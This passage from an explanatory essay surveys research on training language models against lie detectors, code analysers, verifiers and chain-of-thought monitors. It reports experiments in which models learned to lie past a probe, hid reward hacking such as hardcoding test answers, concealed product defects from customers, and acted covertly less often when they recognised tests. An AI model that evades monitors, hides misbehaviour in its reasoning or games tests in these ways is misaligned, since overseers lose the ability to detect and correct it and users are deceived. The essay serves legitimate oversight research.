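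Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen model has five times as many parameters as the smaller one and was hardly better at using the alerts. DeepSeek is newer as well as larger, and the study can't show which of these matters. The results do suggest that developers should pass on only alerts that fit the task, preferably ones with a simple fix, and use a model that can make it. They should also run functional tests, which would have caught nearly all the empty compliance in these experiments.

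Better models will probably break fewer programs, but they still write many insecure ones. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt 186 tasks in real software projects through a coding tool called OpenCode. It met the functional standard on 93 per cent of the tasks and the security standard on 28 per cent. Across three such tools, feedback from FALCON's attacks raised GPT-5.4's average pass rate on the security standard from 20 to 25 per cent, so even with a check that runs the code, it still failed that standard on most tasks.

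None of these studies found a model trying to hide a flaw, but none was designed to look for that. Most of the evidence comes from feedback methods, which don't train the model. The model revises one program over a few rounds and then starts afresh on the next, so it can't learn across tasks which kinds of insecure code the analyser misses. Only reinforcement learning on the analyser's verdict makes that possible. Le and colleagues ran the one independent check on such training. They found that programs that both worked and were secure became rarer as the reward rose, but their combined score doesn't separate programs that stopped working from those that still worked but had flaws the analyser missed.

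## An experiment that trained models against a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a model trained on a filter's verdicts learns which bad outputs will pass, something the coding experiments can't show. The bad outputs were lies, which are easy to check when the researcher controls the facts. They trained language models on labels that depended on a lie detector, varied how many lies the detector caught, and separately measured how often the trained models lied. Some models became more honest, while others lied in more than nine out of ten answers, almost always without setting off the detector.

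The experiment imitates a common way of training chatbots, in which labellers compare two answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. A labeller who can't recognise a lie may prefer it to the truth, for example when a model falsely reports that it has solved a problem. Experts would catch more lies, but their time is expensive. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the work, Cundy said that a thorough check of one coding agent's record could cost thousands of dollars. A developer might therefore send an answer to an expert only if a lie detector flags it. Cundy and Gleave call this SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors).

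### The conversations, the detector and the rewards

Cundy and Gleave used several commercial language models, including GPT-4o, to write DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 invented conversations. Each conversation gives an AI assistant some facts, including at least one it might have a reason to hide, followed by a user's question and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies that there was any and mentions a 12 per cent rise in use. Cundy and Gleave call an answer deceptive if it directly contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

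They used 5 per cent of the conversations to build the detector, 90 per cent to train the models, and the last 5 per cent for the final test. The detector is a probe, the kind of small classifier that Wong and colleagues also used. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. The probe uses the activations from the model's middle layer at the end of an answer to calculate the probability that the answer is a lie, and flags the answer if that probability is above a chosen threshold. With the threshold set to flag only 0.1 per cent of truthful answers, the probe caught most lies. To catch more than 99 per cent of lies, it had to flag more than 10 per cent of truthful answers.

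The probe worked like a legibility filter in that its score depended only on the text of the conversation. It used the original model's activations even when judging a trained model's answers, so the trained model could change the score only by writing something different. The probe was more sophisticated than a code scanner, however. It didn't match patterns in the text, so it wasn't a syntactic monitor, and in an informal check on one conversation it still recognised a lie retold in casual speech, in Russian and in verse. But it was partly sensitive to wording, and Cundy and Gleave managed to write a false answer that it rated as probably true.

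The labellers were simulated. A fixed rule gave a lie 2 points if the detector missed it and −1 if the detector flagged it, and gave the truth 1 point. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turned these rewards into the chance that a labeller would prefer the lie to the truth:

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

This comes to 73 per cent for lies the detector missed and 12 per cent for lies it flagged. Cundy and Gleave's paper gives 5 per cent for flagged lies, but the rewards imply 12 per cent, which agrees with their plain-language summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025).

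Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave first trained it to imitate the preferred answers, then compared two ways of training it further. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight answers to each question and a separate reward model, trained on the labels, scores them. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, uses the labelled pairs to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, so the model does not generate its own answers during training.

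With both methods, the detector affected only the labels. Cundy stressed in his talk that it was not part of the reward during reinforcement learning. A model could learn to evade the detector only indirectly, from the labels or from a reward model that had learned patterns in the detector's outputs.

As an independent check in the final test, GPT-4o read each new answer together with the facts and decided whether it was deceptive. It agreed with the researchers on 91 of 100 answers. When the researchers rechecked the other nine, they decided that three were their own mistakes.

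### When the models lied

The original model lied in about 22 per cent of its answers, usually when, according to the facts, someone was forcing the assistant to lie or when the lie was harmless. Three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 questions, show how much the results varied.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in the training data | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
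|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With the more sensitive detector, GRPO made the model considerably more honest, even though the labellers still preferred any lie that the detector missed. The change from honesty to lying under GRPO was abrupt, with deception rising above 85 per cent once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75 per cent. Cundy and Gleave put the turning point at about 70 per cent in another passage and about 60 per cent in an appendix, so its exact position is uncertain.

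DPO had no such turning point, and deception rose gradually as the detector got worse. It stayed under 25 per cent at the true positive rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it never exceeded 65 per cent. The original model's rate was 22 per cent, so a rate just under 25 per cent is no improvement, but with good detectors DPO brought deception below 22 per cent.

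### How much a lie was worth

Models might lie simply because a weak detector lets enough lies through to make lying worthwhile. The rewards make it possible to test this explanation. Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies, and a model lies without regard to which ones the detector will flag. A share t of its lies earn −1 and the rest earn 2, so on average a lie earns

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

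The truth always earns 1. Indiscriminate lying earns 2 − 3t on average, where t is the true positive rate, so it earns more than the truth only if t is below one third. At a true positive rate of 70 per cent, it earns −0.1.

The reward model learned from the labellers' choices rather than from the points, but this makes little difference. If it couldn't distinguish missed lies from flagged ones, it would learn only how often labellers preferred lies overall, which is less than half the time once the detector catches more than about 38 per cent of lies.

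Widespread lying at 70 per cent therefore means that the model had learned which lies the detector misses. Lying earns more reward than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of the model's own lies, whatever share it catches in the dataset. When Cundy and Gleave applied the threshold they had used in training, the detector missed almost all the lies of the deceptive GRPO models. This is a much clearer case of evasive transparency than anything in the coding experiments, because the models kept deceiving users in answers that the detector classed as honest.

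Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO models learned how often labellers preferred lies overall but mostly failed to learn what the successful lies had in common. A model that lied exactly as often as the labellers preferred lies would lie in 73 per cent of answers if the detector caught no lies and 12 per cent if it caught them all, with the rate falling in a straight line between the two. At a true positive rate of 82 per cent, that predicts lies in 23 per cent of answers, and the DPO model in the table lied in 15 per cent. They found that DPO models stayed much closer to this line than GRPO models did.

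### Why honesty depended on what training found

In this experiment, a lie that the detector misses earns 2 points and the truth earns 1, so as long as the detector misses some lies, a model can score higher by telling those than by being honest. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory, in which the agent always finds the best use of its effort, all of these models would have ended up lying. The honest ones stayed honest either because training didn't find the higher-scoring lies or because something kept the models from telling them.

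A more accurate detector makes the lies that get past it harder to find. Cundy and Gleave trained on 58,500 pairs of answers. A detector that catches 57 per cent of the lies misses about 25,000, and a reward model can learn what those have in common. A detector that catches 95 per cent misses about 2,900.

A reward model that learns more from the same examples should therefore need a better detector if the trained model is to stay honest. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a reward model on the points themselves instead of on the labellers' choices. With this stronger reward model, GRPO produced honest models only when the detector caught more than about 75 per cent of lies, compared with about 60 per cent for the ordinary one. As the detector's true positive rate fell from 88 to 70 per cent, the proportion of undetected lies that the stronger reward model recognised rose from 35 to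 55 per cent, and the trained model's deception rate rose from about 25 to about 90 per cent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest gain in recognition explains the whole increase in deception.

Exploration matters because a model must produce a successful lie before reinforcement learning can reinforce that behaviour. GRPO gives the model many chances, with eight answers to each question and about 150,000 in total. DPO has only one fixed pair of answers for each question, so it is hard to separate the features that helped a lie pass from everything else about that conversation.

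The remaining factor is KL regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, in this case the model as it was before GRPO or DPO began. It was fairly honest, since imitating the preferred answers hadn't taught it to lie much. In GRPO, training maximises

J = R − β × D_KL

where R is the reward, D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have moved from what the reference would probably have written, and β sets the size of the penalty.

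The value of β can strongly affect how often a model lies, as a simplified example shows. Under this kind of penalty, the best possible model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. An undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, so the odds of an undetected lie relative to a truthful answer grow by a factor of exp(1/β). Suppose the reference model tells one undetected lie for every 99 truthful answers. If β is 0.5, the odds grow about sevenfold, and the best model lies 7 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, they grow about 22,000-fold, and it lies more than 99 per cent of the time.

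The experiments followed the same general pattern when the detector caught about 68 per cent of lies. When regularisation was weak (β below 0.05), about 90 per cent of the answers were undetected lies. With stronger regularisation, the paper reports that deception fell towards zero, while *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it fell to about 25 per cent. At the weakest regularisation settings, the writing also deteriorated until every answer followed the same template.

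With a detector that caught about 91 per cent of lies, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn to score them higher, so its scores did little to push the model being trained towards them. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent of lies, DPO models lied in fewer than 10 per cent of their answers at every value of β.

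Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies, a method like DPO that limits exploration, and strong regularisation towards an honest model. They also advise keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted. These precautions make it harder for the model to reach the lies that training rewards, but they don't reduce the reward for those lies. Regularisation may also be hard to keep strong in practice, since developers of reasoning models have, according to Cundy and Gleave, been using ever smaller values of β.

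### Stricter thresholds and random checks

The deceptive GRPO models had learned to keep their lies below the detector's threshold, but the lies still looked different from the truth. Nearly all the lies from the model trained at 57 per cent scored below the threshold, yet many scored much higher than truthful answers did. A stricter threshold could catch many of them, but it would also produce more false positives. It would be less useful for the DPO model, whose answers also had raised scores even though 85 per cent of them were truthful.

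The developer would still need a reason to tighten the threshold, since the original setting would raise few alerts. If she then trained the model with the stricter setting, it could adapt again, though with fewer successful lies to learn from.

Random checks avoid this problem, because a model can't make them less likely by changing its wording. By the same arithmetic as before, if experts review a random third or more of all answers and always recognise a lie, lying no longer scores better than telling the truth. In Cundy and Gleave's main worked example, half of 120,000 answers are lies, and the detector catches 80 per cent of the lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the truthful answers. Experts review 48,600 flagged answers, plus 6,000 to build the detector, or 45.5 per cent of the total. If they reviewed the same number of answers at random instead, a lie would earn 0.64 on average,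 less than the 1 earned by a truthful answer. (Cundy and Gleave give −0.29, which doesn't follow from their formula but is also below 1.) Wong and colleagues' random monitors had a similar advantage.

The detector saves money when lies are rarer. Suppose only 10 per cent of the answers are lies, and the developer uses a cheaper detector that still catches 80 per cent of lies but also flags 5 per cent of truthful answers. Experts then review 18,000 answers, or 15 per cent of the total. If they chose those answers at random, a lie would receive an average reward of about 1.5, so training would favour lying. If they use the detector to choose, a lie told without regard to the detector receives an average of −0.4. Developers therefore have good financial reasons to use a detector, but they lose the protection of inspections that a model can't predict.

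Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version in which no expert reviews the flagged answers and all of them get −1, even the truthful ones. It worked about as well with detectors that caught 80 to 90 per cent of lies. In preliminary runs with detectors that caught more, deception rose again, and one model trained with a detector that caught about 95 per cent lied far more than expected. They suggest that the false positives may have given the reward model extra information about how the detector worked.

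### Larger models and unprompted lies

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave are among the co-authors, so this isn't an independent replication. The original study compared only three sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and found no clear trend. There was reason to expect larger models to do worse, since a larger reward model should need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

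As before, accurate detectors produced mostly honest models and less accurate ones produced more deception, although the increase was less steep. Larger models did better. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent for the largest. Part of this difference existed before training, when the smallest models lied about 80 per cent of the time and the largest less than 20 per cent. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that at lower true positive rates larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, but the larger models' more honest starting point offset this.

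The cheaper version without experts also did better this time. It matched the full version even when a poorly fitting detector flagged about half of the truthful answers, and the rise in deception that Cundy and Gleave had seen did not recur.

The new study also suggests that the original one undercounted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o stricter instructions that covered misleading omissions as well as direct contradictions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 70 per cent detector, GPT-4o classed 57.5 per cent of answers as deceptive under the old instructions and 74 per cent under the new ones. A person who didn't know either verdict agreed with the new one in 28 of the 33 cases where the two differed. The undercount was largest for the model trained under pressure to deceive, where an accurate count mattered most.

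The share of truthful answers that a detector wrongly flagged also depended on the data used to build it. Hollinsworth and colleagues report in their summary that, at a true positive rate of 90 per cent, a detector built from DolusChat flagged 0.3 per cent of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9 per cent for Qwen. Detectors built from other collections of true and false statements flagged 3.7 to 14 per cent for Llama and 43 to 67 per cent for Qwen. Models trained with these other detectors were about as honest, but experts would have had to review so many truthful answers that much of the saving would disappear.

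A small study by a separate group is consistent with the DPO results. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to choose the less toxic of several answers and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on those choices. The toxic share of the model's answers fell from 23 to 14 per cent. Afterwards, both the original probe and new probes that had not been used in the training could still recognise toxic answers. But Wehner and Fritz ran the training only once and tested only 100 prompts, so the improvement was about nine answers. Toxicity is also easier to see in a text than a lie is.

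Hollinsworth and colleagues call DolusChat "somewhat contrived" because the facts that expose each lie are always in the conversation, where another language model could read them. Both studies trained models on this one dataset, and neither tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The simulated labellers followed a fixed rule that always favoured undetected lies, so the experiments show how models respond to an incentive to lie but not how often real labellers create one. DolusChat also has no measure of how useful an answer is, although judging usefulness is the main reason to employ ordinary labellers.

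The detector's true positive rate may also be misleading for lies that models tell without being instructed to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected the models' own answers and separated instructed lies from unprompted ones. The detector distinguished the instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly, but at its usual threshold it flagged only 9 per cent of the unprompted lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent of those from a 70-billion-parameter one. At a 9 per cent detection rate, such a lie would earn an average of 1.73 points under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, so a model could gain from telling it without first learning to evade the detector. Many of the unprompted lies were subtle, however, and in several the model disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as in the truthful answer.

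## Experiments on training reasoning to be readable

The models in the lie-detector experiment answered without writing out their reasoning. When a model does write it out, a developer can try to train the model to make its reasoning clear enough for a reader to spot mistakes or bad intentions. Early work on this used school mathematics, where the problem was that people couldn't follow the reasoning.

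### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several times in one long solution, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with little time to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

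To keep the solutions checkable, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which reads a solution and estimates whether it is correct. In half of its attempts, the prover plays a "helpful" role and earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In the other half, it plays a "sneaky" role and earns reward for wrong ones that the verifier rates as correct. Each round starts with a new verifier trained on earlier solutions of both kinds, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

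Let v be the verifier's score, and let q be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The theory behind the game requires a reward r(v, q) that meets two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Under the first condition, a helpful prover can never gain by making a wrong answer convincing. Under the second, the more convincing of two correct solutions earns a higher reward. The version that worked best in practice departed slightly from this by giving every solution with a below-average score the same penalty, even correct ones.

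Kirchner and colleagues then collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each solution. The training had not used these judgements, so they were an independent check on readability. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they did as well as on solutions from the model before training. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot. The evidence for this second result is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgements.

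The readable solutions were correct less often than those from a model rewarded only for correct answers. The helpful prover improved about half as much as that model did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original accuracy figures at about 60 per cent for the readable model and 80 per cent for the model rewarded only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

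The game also depends on knowing the right answers. In a variant, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, which amounts to training on a legibility filter alone. They stopped each round once fewer than 20 per cent of the prover's answers were correct. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, but people showed no significant improvement in judging the prover's work, a result that also comes from the flawed pilot. The verifier's size mattered too. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute made the training unstable, although better settings might have helped in both cases.

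Even with known answers, if the helpful and sneaky provers develop different writing styles, the verifier can learn to tell them apart by style without finding any mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this happened with another version of the reward, where throughout training a very small model could easily tell which prover had written a solution.

They suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in its own way and training another to write up the result. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, and the translator kept accuracy at 56.9 per cent while writing for a verifier. A single model trained with a version of the original game got only 22.3 per cent. But they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. When the solver is wrong, a translator that keeps its answer has to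 argue for something false.

A mathematical proof is useful however its author found it, but a developer who wants to know why an agent left out a permission check needs the agent's own reasoning to be informative. A clear account written afterwards by another model is not enough.

### Pressure on the reasoning and pressure on the answer

Kirchner and colleagues warned that any training pressure on a model's reasoning might encourage it to hide its intentions. OpenAI later reported that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave.

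The obvious precaution is to show the grader only the final output, although developers have sometimes exposed the reasoning by accident. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows that this precaution can also fail, for two reasons.

If a developer penalises an agent whenever its final message shows that it skipped a permission check, the agent's reasoning may also come to look safe, for two reasons. First, the same model writes the message and the reasoning, so a habit of making messages look safe may spread to the reasoning. Second, each word the model writes depends on what it has already written, so reasoning that looks safe makes a safe-looking message more likely. When that message earns a good score, reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that came before it.

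Each cause has a remedy. One is to have separate models write the reasoning and the output, so that habits can't spread through shared parameters. The other is to apply the penalty for a bad output only to the output's words, so that it doesn't directly train the reasoning. The paper reports that its remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. *Monitorability is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that concealment a model learns from having its outputs judged can carry over to tasks it never trained on.

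### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Leaving the reasoning alone may not keep it useful either. An earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and others, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), found that models can start to conceal misbehaviour in their reasoning even when training puts no pressure on that reasoning. *Monitorability is Trainable* therefore adds a separate training stage that rewards reasoning according to how much it helps to predict the output that follows.

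The model makes n attempts at a problem x, each with its own reasoning z and output o. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((π(oᵢ | x, z₁) + … + π(oᵢ | x, zₙ)) / n)]

Here π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model writes output o after problem x and reasoning z, and |oᵢ| is the length of output oᵢ. The first logarithm uses the attempt's own reasoning, while the second averages the probability over the reasoning from all n attempts, including its own.

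For example, with eight attempts and an output of length 1, suppose the output has a probability of 80 per cent after its own reasoning and 10 per cent after the reasoning from each of the other seven attempts. The average is then about 19 per cent, and the reward is log(0.8/0.1875), or about 1.45. If the output is equally likely after the reasoning from all eight attempts, the reward is zero, however sensible the reasoning sounds. Reasoning that describes a general method receives little reward when the program that follows merely stores the answers to the visible tests, because the description makes that program little more likely.

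For each problem, Anwar and colleagues also gave the same reward to all attempts in the most informative quarter. Improving reasoning that is already clear earns no extra reward, so training concentrates on the worst cases.

A model could earn this reward without becoming any easier to understand. It might develop a private code, in which an innocent phrase about tidy variable names always precedes a certain kind of cheating. The phrase would predict the output very well, but a reader wouldn't know what it meant. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limited how far training could change the outputs that follow any given reasoning text. They measured the change with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

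χ² = the sum, over all possible outputs, of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

Suppose, as a simplification, that only two outputs are possible, and that a reasoning text used to lead to honest code 90 per cent of the time and to cheating 10 per cent of the time. A limit of 0.4, the value used for the main coding result, would let cheating rise to about 29 per cent. The limit discourages new codes but doesn't rule them out. It also leaves the model free to write different reasoning, so the model's overall behaviour can change a great deal.

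The reward does not include any monitor's verdict. A verdict would give the model a particular monitor to evade, and a label of "suspicious" or "not suspicious" gives little information about how the reasoning should change. A verdict would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the developer anticipated.

The price of this generality is that the reward may favour the wrong information. The earlier paper divides what the reasoning reveals into two parts:

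I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. X is the problem, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y whatever the monitor is meant to detect, such as cheating. The new reward is meant to increase the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the information the monitor needs, and the second is everything else the reasoning reveals about the output, such as which variable names the program will use. Reasoning can't help a monitor unless it is informative about the output, but it can be informative about the output without helping the monitor detect cheating.

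### Revelation and replacement

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways such training can make a model easier to monitor. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In replacement, both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Suppose a coding agent used to describe a sound method and then cheat. After revelation, it would still cheat but say so in its reasoning. After replacement, it would describe a sound method and follow it.

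They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that they had deliberately taught to hide cheating. The model wrote short Python programs and could see two of the three tests for each problem. Its reward depended on passing the visible tests and on keeping a monitor from flagging its reasoning. By the end of training, 86 per cent of its programs for new problems passed the visible tests but failed the full set, and the monitor caught 1.4 per cent of these hacks.

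The researchers then trained this model on the new reward, without rewarding it for passing tests or satisfying a monitor. The table gives averages over several runs. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all programs, and false alarms are the percentage of other programs that the monitor flagged.

| Training | Correct | Hacks | Failed the visible tests | Hacks caught | False alarms |
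|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 11.2 | 86.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| New reward with the limit | 48.6 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| New reward without the limit | 20.7 | 10.7 | 68.6 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 26.5 | 64.4 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

With the limit, the monitor caught far more hacks and false alarms remained rare. About three quarters of the programs it flagged were hacks, compared with less than a quarter without the limit. Without the limit, the monitor caught a larger share of hacks, but more than two thirds of the programs failed even the tests shown to the model. A developer who looked only at hacking and detection would have wrongly chosen this version.

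Some false alarms may have correctly identified plans to cheat. When Anwar and colleagues kept the limit but stopped giving special attention to the least informative reasoning, one run produced many failed attempts to cheat. The reasoning described a plan to store the visible answers, and the monitor flagged it, but the program failed to carry it out. The scoring counted these flags as false alarms because the programs hadn't passed the visible tests.

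Most of the improvement came from replacing the model's reasoning. The researchers gave the original, cheating model reasoning written by the repaired models and had it write the code that followed. It solved 47.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 12.0 per cent after its own reasoning. The repaired models solved 48.2 per cent when they wrote the code themselves. The original model could therefore already turn good reasoning into correct code, and the repair mainly led it to write such reasoning. The repair hardly changed how often a given piece of reasoning led to correct code.

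The repaired models also revealed more of their remaining hacks in their reasoning. On a problem that required converting degrees to radians, the original model's reasoning gave the general formula, but its program only returned stored answers for 90 and 60 degrees. A repaired model wrote the same sort of program after reasoning that it was "only handling these specific cases", and the monitor flagged it. Detection might also have risen because the repaired models hacked on easier problems or in more obvious ways, but the monitor still caught 38 per cent of their hacks on problems where the original model had also hacked, and 42 per cent of their hacks of the original model's usual kind.

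Longer reasoning alone does not explain the result. Rewarding only length produced reasoning of almost the same average length, but the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of hacks. Copying is harder to rule out completely. About a third of the repaired models' reasoning texts contained part of the program, so in those cases the monitor was partly reading the output. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied parts, the monitor still caught 35.6 per cent of hacks. Among texts that had never contained a copy, it caught 27 per cent, still far above 1.4 per cent.

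The route a model takes depends on what it can already do. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had made open cheating rare, because the monitor penalised it, but had left honest solutions easy to find. On problems that a model can't solve honestly, it may have nothing to replace cheating with. The same reward could then produce a model that cheats as often as before and writes about it openly.

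### What stayed hidden

Even after the repair, the monitor caught only 37 per cent of hacks. The hacks it missed fell from about 85 per cent of all programs to about 17 per cent, mostly because the models cheated less. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4 per cent of hacks, as it did before the repair, the share would have fallen to about 26 per cent.

A further test helps explain the remaining misses. Anwar and colleagues had a language model judge whether each program followed the plan in its reasoning. The share that did rose from 7 to 79 per cent with the repair. In this test, the monitor caught 65 of the repaired models' 88 hacks that followed the stated plan, but only 6 of the 56 that didn't. Most of the missed hacks therefore still came with misleading reasoning. The other 23 matched their stated plans, and a better monitor might have caught some of them. The monitor in this experiment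 was an unmodified copy of the small Qwen model.

Detection was better in a customer-service test with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Training on invented documents had taught the model to deny product defects without revealing why in its reasoning, though it was never rewarded for concealment. Before the repair, the model denied the defect in 55.6 per cent of answers about defective products, and a monitor recognised 39.5 per cent of those denials from the reasoning. After the repair, the model denied the defect in 24.5 per cent of answers, and the monitor recognised 93.1 per cent of the denials. Undetected denials fell from about 34 per cent of answers to less than 2 per cent.

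None of these tests shows how long the improvement lasts. A developer would normally go on training the model for other purposes, which could make the reasoning less informative again. Anwar and colleagues say that further work must also test models that actively try to evade monitoring. They accept that no training reward can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that looks open while staying able to conceal things when it matters. Long, multi-step tasks also pose a practical problem because the method has to compare each output with several alternative lines of reasoning.

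### Why readable reasoning is not good conduct

Before being trained to conceal defects, the customer-service model denied them in 0.7 per cent of answers. The repaired model still denied them in 24.5 per cent, about 35 times as often, although its reasoning usually revealed the denial. Readable reasoning helps a company that checks it and stops the answer, but not a customer who sees only the answer.

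In this case, removing the limit would have improved the model's conduct, because the model then stopped denying defects altogether. In the coding test, however, removing it produced mostly broken programs. The reward doesn't distinguish between these results, because it is high whenever the reasoning and output match, whether the program the model explains and writes is honest or dishonest.

Tests with harmful requests gave similarly mixed results. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on three sets of such requests, then had monitors read part of its reasoning and predict whether the answer would be safe. Unsafe answers fell from 25.7 to 19.0 per cent on HarmBench but rose slightly on SORRY-Bench, from 21.9 to 22.8 per cent. Even so, one monitor's accuracy, giving safe and unsafe answers equal weight, rose from 64 to 75 per cent on HarmBench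 and from 65 to 70 per cent on SORRY-Bench.

Much of the improvement on HarmBench came from removing misleading signs of danger. Before training, the model often wrote that it would comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer. Among partial reasoning texts that led to safe answers, the share containing a plan to comply fell from 69 to 24 per cent after training. Reasoning can therefore make a model look worse than it is, and a developer who penalised such plans would have penalised many safe answers.

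Readers also tend to assume that clear reasoning produced the model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer, then tested whether anyone could identify the important steps from the text alone. This worked reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

Anwar and colleagues' figures for GPT-OSS-120B support the same conclusion. On a set of hard science questions, the model's ordinary reasoning scored 3.79 out of 4 on Emmons and colleagues' combined measures of legibility and coverage, which means it explained its answers clearly and almost completely. But only 42 per cent of the reasoning texts contained any single passage that detectably changed the probability of the model's final answer. After training on the new reward, the figure was between 43 and 46 per cent, a difference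 small enough to be due to chance.

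## What developers and testers have observed in frontier models

Anwar and colleagues could measure the effect of their repair training because they had taught the model to cheat and kept a copy from before the repair. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, rarely have such a clean comparison. They change many parts of the training from one model to the next, and they look for bad behaviour mostly with tests that the model may recognise. Less misbehaviour in those tests may therefore reflect evaluation awareness instead of safer behaviour.

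In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which predates today's models, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to behave badly when they saw a hidden trigger. They found that safety training failed to remove this behaviour and could even teach the models to hide it better.

### Training against covert actions

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's reasoning models not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it from the user. Covert actions became much rarer in their tests but did not disappear. The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they acted covertly less often when they mentioned it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that this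 training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

A little arithmetic shows why this awareness makes the result hard to read. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, u its rate of covert action in tests it doesn't recognise, and r its rate in tests it does. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × r

Suppose a model acts covertly 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and 2 per cent of the time when it does. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is 8.4 per cent. If training only raises that share to four fifths, the measured rate falls to 3.6 per cent. In real use, the model would still act covertly 10 per cent of the time, unless it mistook real use for a test. A real improvement would lower that 10 per cent, but testers can't tell from the measured rate alone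 whether it has changed.

A test can also mislead because it resembles the training, even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in 2025 when they studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks used in the company's real training. Learning to cheat made the models misbehave in other ways too. The researchers then gave them safety training using ordinary chat conversations. This improved their behaviour in chat more than in agentic tasks, because the training hadn't covered agentic tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem largely solved.

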